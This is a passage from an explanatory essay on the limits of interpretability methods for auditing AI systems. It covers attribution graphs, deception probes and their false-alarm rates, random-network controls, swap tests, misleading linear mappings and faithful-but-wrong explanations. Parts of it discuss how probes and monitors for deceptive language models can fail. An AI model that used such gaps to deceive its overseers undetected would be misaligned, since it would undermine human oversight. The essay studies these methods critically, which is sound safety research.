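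The remainder is whatever the features don't capture. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers replaced a small, 18-layer language model with a version that used only features. This version predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular answer, the researchers add the remainder back as an unexplained quantity, so that the output exactly matches the original's. They reported that this method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

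The published examples presumably come from that quarter. They can be accurate and still provide little evidence about the other three quarters. Investigators of a dangerous incident can't choose an easier prompt.

### Reading one fact at a time

An auditor may want to know only one thing, such as whether a model believes what it has just written. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a network's activity. In 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception by a Llama model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in Apollo's tests. Apollo still judged them insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

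If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million responses such a probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. It could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely.

A probe can also appear to find something in a network that has learned nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe of this untrained network still predicted better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

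The likely reason is that even a random network responds differently to "awful" and "wonderful", and the probe can learn from its own training labels which word is positive. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a random copy of the network. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on the trained network and 75% of the time on the random copy, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Then only 15 of the 40 percentage points above chance can be evidence of something the network learned.

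Li and colleagues' test for world models also requires that the network use the information, and a probe doesn't test this even when it beats the random copy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that the activity must be able to misrepresent the world. A probe doesn't test this either. In the vault example, copying the activity from a case with a diamond into a case without one should make the system act as if the diamond were there.

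Beliefs are especially hard to label when people don't know the truth. One method avoids labels by looking for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1:

P(statement) + P(negation) = 1

Truth has this property, but so do many other things, including whether a particular person agrees with the statement. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the truth, and so found something closer to the human simulator than to the direct translator.

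When a model is trained to describe internal activity in words, its descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for. The natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used in its audits has two parts. One turns the activity into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

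A description can be false even if the model's activity can be reconstructed from it. If the part that writes descriptions always wrote "Paris" when the model was representing Rome, the part that reconstructs the activity could learn to treat "Paris" as Rome and still reconstruct it perfectly. Both parts start from language models that already use words in their ordinary senses, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule it out. Researchers could check a description by editing it, reconstructing the activity from the edited text and putting the result back into the model. If the description is accurate, changing "Rome" to "Athens" should change the model's answers to match.

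### Two ways to compute "exactly one"

Suppose a network takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs yes if exactly one of them is true. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "only A" and "only B", and output yes if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | No | No | No | No | No |
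| True | False | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False | True | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| True | True | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The two methods give the same answers on all four inputs, so the answers don't show which one the network uses. To find out, researchers can run the network with only B true, but replace one intermediate value with its value from a run with only A true. Under the first method, both intermediate values are the same in the two runs, so replacing either one changes nothing. Under the second, replacing the value of "only B" changes it from yes to no. Since "only A" is also no, the answer becomes no.

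Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Both methods pass the first test on any network that gives the right answers. The second test is stricter, but many rival explanations may still pass it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exactly one of A and B". The network had two layers of three neurons, small enough to check exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answers on its own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activity. They also searched the network for places where it might carry out either of two candidate methods, and found 159 matches with perfect swap scores, including some for each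 method.

This is probably partly because an interpretation only has to sort each neuron's activity into yes and no. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when only A is true, 1.5 when only B is true and 2.5 when both are. With the dividing line at 0.5, the neuron computes "A or B". At 1.25 it computes "B", and at 2 it computes "A and B". Six neurons with three readings each would have up to 729 combined interpretations.

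When Méloux and colleagues increased each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further. A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also does vastly more tasks, so these trends don't show how many rival explanations it would have.

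Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also consider whether several explanations might be acceptable. In physics, for example, Lagrange's and Hamilton's descriptions of a mechanical system give the same predictions.

That comparison is reassuring only if the rival explanations make the same predictions wherever people will rely on them. A network with two yes-or-no inputs has four possible input combinations, so researchers can test them all. Two explanations of a language model can make the same predictions for every prompt tested so far and still differ on an important untested one. They may also differ on what will happen if developers remove part of the model or train it further.

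Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, which researchers can approach even if they can't inspect it directly. It would be a remarkable coincidence, they say, for a badly wrong explanation to predict the network's activity at each layer. Philosophers of science make the same argument about electrons, which nobody has seen but which explain many observations.

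The more an explanation correctly predicts, the more reason there is to trust it. It would be surprising if a false explanation correctly predicted how strongly thousands of neurons activate on new inputs. Sorting six neurons into yes and no is much easier, and tens of thousands of interpretations did so correctly for Méloux and colleagues' network.

### When the mapping does the work

To run a swap test, researchers need a mapping that specifies which combination of the network's numbers represents a quantity such as the carry. They usually train the mapping to get the highest possible swap score. A flexible enough mapping can do the calculation itself, so Li and colleagues allowed only a simple function in their test.

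Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can get a perfect swap score on any network that does the task if nothing limits the mapping. The most important assumption is that every input gives the network a different internal state, which seems to be nearly true of language models. The mapping can then identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer, and substitute a state that makes the network give that answer.

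They also trained flexible mappings in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the language model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines which of the two people is giving. The mappings reached perfect swap scores even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. These explanations would fail the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, because they fit a random network as well as a trained one.

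The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can add and subtract multiples of the network's numbers but can't look anything up. In the mango task, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, as they should. But other research suggests that networks represent some quantities nonlinearly, and a linear mapping could miss those. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

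Testing mappings on new cases also helps. When the researchers tested a flexible mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it scored low. It did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the new cases have to be different enough to reveal a mapping that has only memorised its training cases.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Some early theories held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's, but critics argued that almost anything would qualify if any mapping were allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the idea that a network runs an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to corresponding changes. They accept that this leaves open which mappings to allow, and think the question is best approached through generalisation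 and prediction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that matching responses don't reveal where in the network each quantity is. To locate the quantities, researchers need a stricter standard that assigns each one its own separate part of the network.

Even linear mappings can produce false explanations. Suppose a network contains two numbers. The first, d, is +1 when a sum has a 1 to carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later part of the network uses it. The second, s, raises or lowers the tens digit of the answer. A linear mapping can describe the same state by d and s − 3d, since those two values determine s.

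Now suppose a researcher changes d from +1 to −1 and holds s − 3d fixed. Because 3d falls by 6, s must also fall by 6, which lowers the tens digit. The researcher wrongly concludes that d controls the carry, when s controls it and the mapping has only linked d to s.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such false connections in real language models. They trained a slightly more flexible version of the standard linear mapping to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "the man" led to "is" and "the woman" to "are". English has no such rule, but with this mapping the swaps still produced the verbs the rule predicts.

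The same kind of mapping also found a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, and a researcher might easily have believed the result. The model normally got 99.1% of two-digit sums right. It still got 98.8% right when the team removed the two dimensions of activity that the mapping had found, and about 99.1% when they removed two random dimensions instead. The two that the mapping found may have mattered a little, but the model clearly didn't depend on them. The team acknowledges that other parts of the network could have compensated.

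They also looked at where ordinary sentences and sums fell among the states that produced each output. For a real feature, subject-verb agreement, ordinary singular sentences already fell in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences fell in the plural region. For the false features, ordinary inputs fell in a neutral area between the two regions, and only the researchers' swaps moved them out. Any team that reports a high swap score could also run this check and the removal test.

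### New inputs and worst cases

An explanation can describe a network accurately on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones. In 2023 Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the networks' internal activity with common research methods, either keeping only the few dimensions along which it varied most or sorting similar activity into groups. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on inputs like those used in training, but less so on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

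A simplified version of a network could mislead an auditor because researchers choose the simplification to suit the inputs they have. If those inputs never nest brackets more than five deep, a dimension that matters only at depth eight looks like noise, and leaving it out doesn't make the simplification less accurate on them. An auditor could understand the simplified network perfectly and still make wrong predictions about the real one. Those predictions would be least reliable in unusual situations, such as a new attack on the vault, where the auditor most needs them.

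A proof about a model's accuracy covers every possible input. In 2024 Gross and colleagues tried to turn explanations of small transformers into proofs of how accurate the transformers were. Each transformer had to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the transformer on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this requires no understanding of how it works and is infeasible for a language model.

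Someone who understands the network can write a much shorter proof. For example, if the network always gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can deal with those two steps separately instead of checking every combination. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of writing such proofs on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed an accuracy further below the networks' true accuracy. The guarantee was closer to the true accuracy when the explanation behind the proof was more faithful. Proof length and the strength of the guarantee can therefore be used together to measure understanding, whether or not people find the explanation convincing.

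The main obstacle was the many small effects that the explanations treated as noise. Suppose 100 of them can each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel out, and their total is usually around 1 in either direction. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all lower the lead, by 10 in total. If the lead is 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't guarantee that any of its answers is right.

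A large language model has far more of these effects, spread over many layers. To keep the guarantee strong, researchers would have to explain the noise as well, or calculate it exactly, and either would make the proof longer. They could instead assume the effects are independent, as the Alignment Research Center's estimates do by default, but that would give an estimate rather than a proof.

### True of the model, false of the world

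Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if researchers overcome all these difficulties and explain a model correctly, the explanation may still be wrong about the world, even when the model's predictions are accurate. Checking predictions compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and checking faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither check compares how the model reaches its answers with how the world produces the outcomes.

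Their first example comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who studied networks that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the original sources, partly by using the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Positive and negative images came from different places, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis. Swapping the markers between images changed the networks' predictions far more than swapping random patches, which confirmed that the explanation was faithful. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

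More testing exposed that mistake, but it can't expose every mistake. Suppose that in every hospital, patients with the disease lie down for their X-rays and healthy patients stand. A model that detects posture will make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, however many hospitals test it. An X-ray of a sick patient standing would reveal the difference, but the data contains none. Someone would have to suspect posture and take such an X-ray on purpose, which requires knowledge about the disease that neither check supplies.

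In Oh and Jin's last case, the model is right about every possible input. It could still reach its answers by a different process from the one at work in the world, just as the two ways of computing "exactly one of A and B" give the same answers by different steps. A scientist with a faithful explanation of such a model might believe something true about the world, but the model's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness would not justify that belief. Another scientist, whose equally accurate model used the wrong process, would have the same evidence for a false belief.

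Developers could respond by building the right causal structure into the model, as Mao and colleagues did when they supplied the form of the equations of motion. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model can describe the world, but they point out that the designers supplied that part of the description. Where the designers left the model free, it may still work differently from the world. Mao and colleagues could check the constants their network found only because the true values were already known.

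Ayonrinde and Jaburi take nearly the opposite view, that it would be a miracle if a network predicted new cases so well without capturing some of the real structure behind them. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim only that success makes the right structure likely, while Oh and Jin show that success doesn't guarantee it. The network that predicted orbits without learning a sensible law of gravity is a reason not to rely too much on predictive success.

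To predict what an AI system will do, an auditor needs a faithful account of its world model, including any mistakes in it. To judge whether the system's plan is safe, the auditor also needs to know whether the model is right about the world. For example, a drone's model might predict that a ball will land after 1.4 seconds because it sets g to 20 m/s². An explanation that reports this is faithful, but the auditor has to know that g is really about 9.8 m/s² to see that the plan is dangerous. Radiologists already knew that a marker on an X-ray isn't a symptom, so a faithful explanation was enough to show them the networks' mistake. If a model relied on a pattern in human cells that no biologist had noticed, biologists would have to run an experiment to find out whether the model was right.
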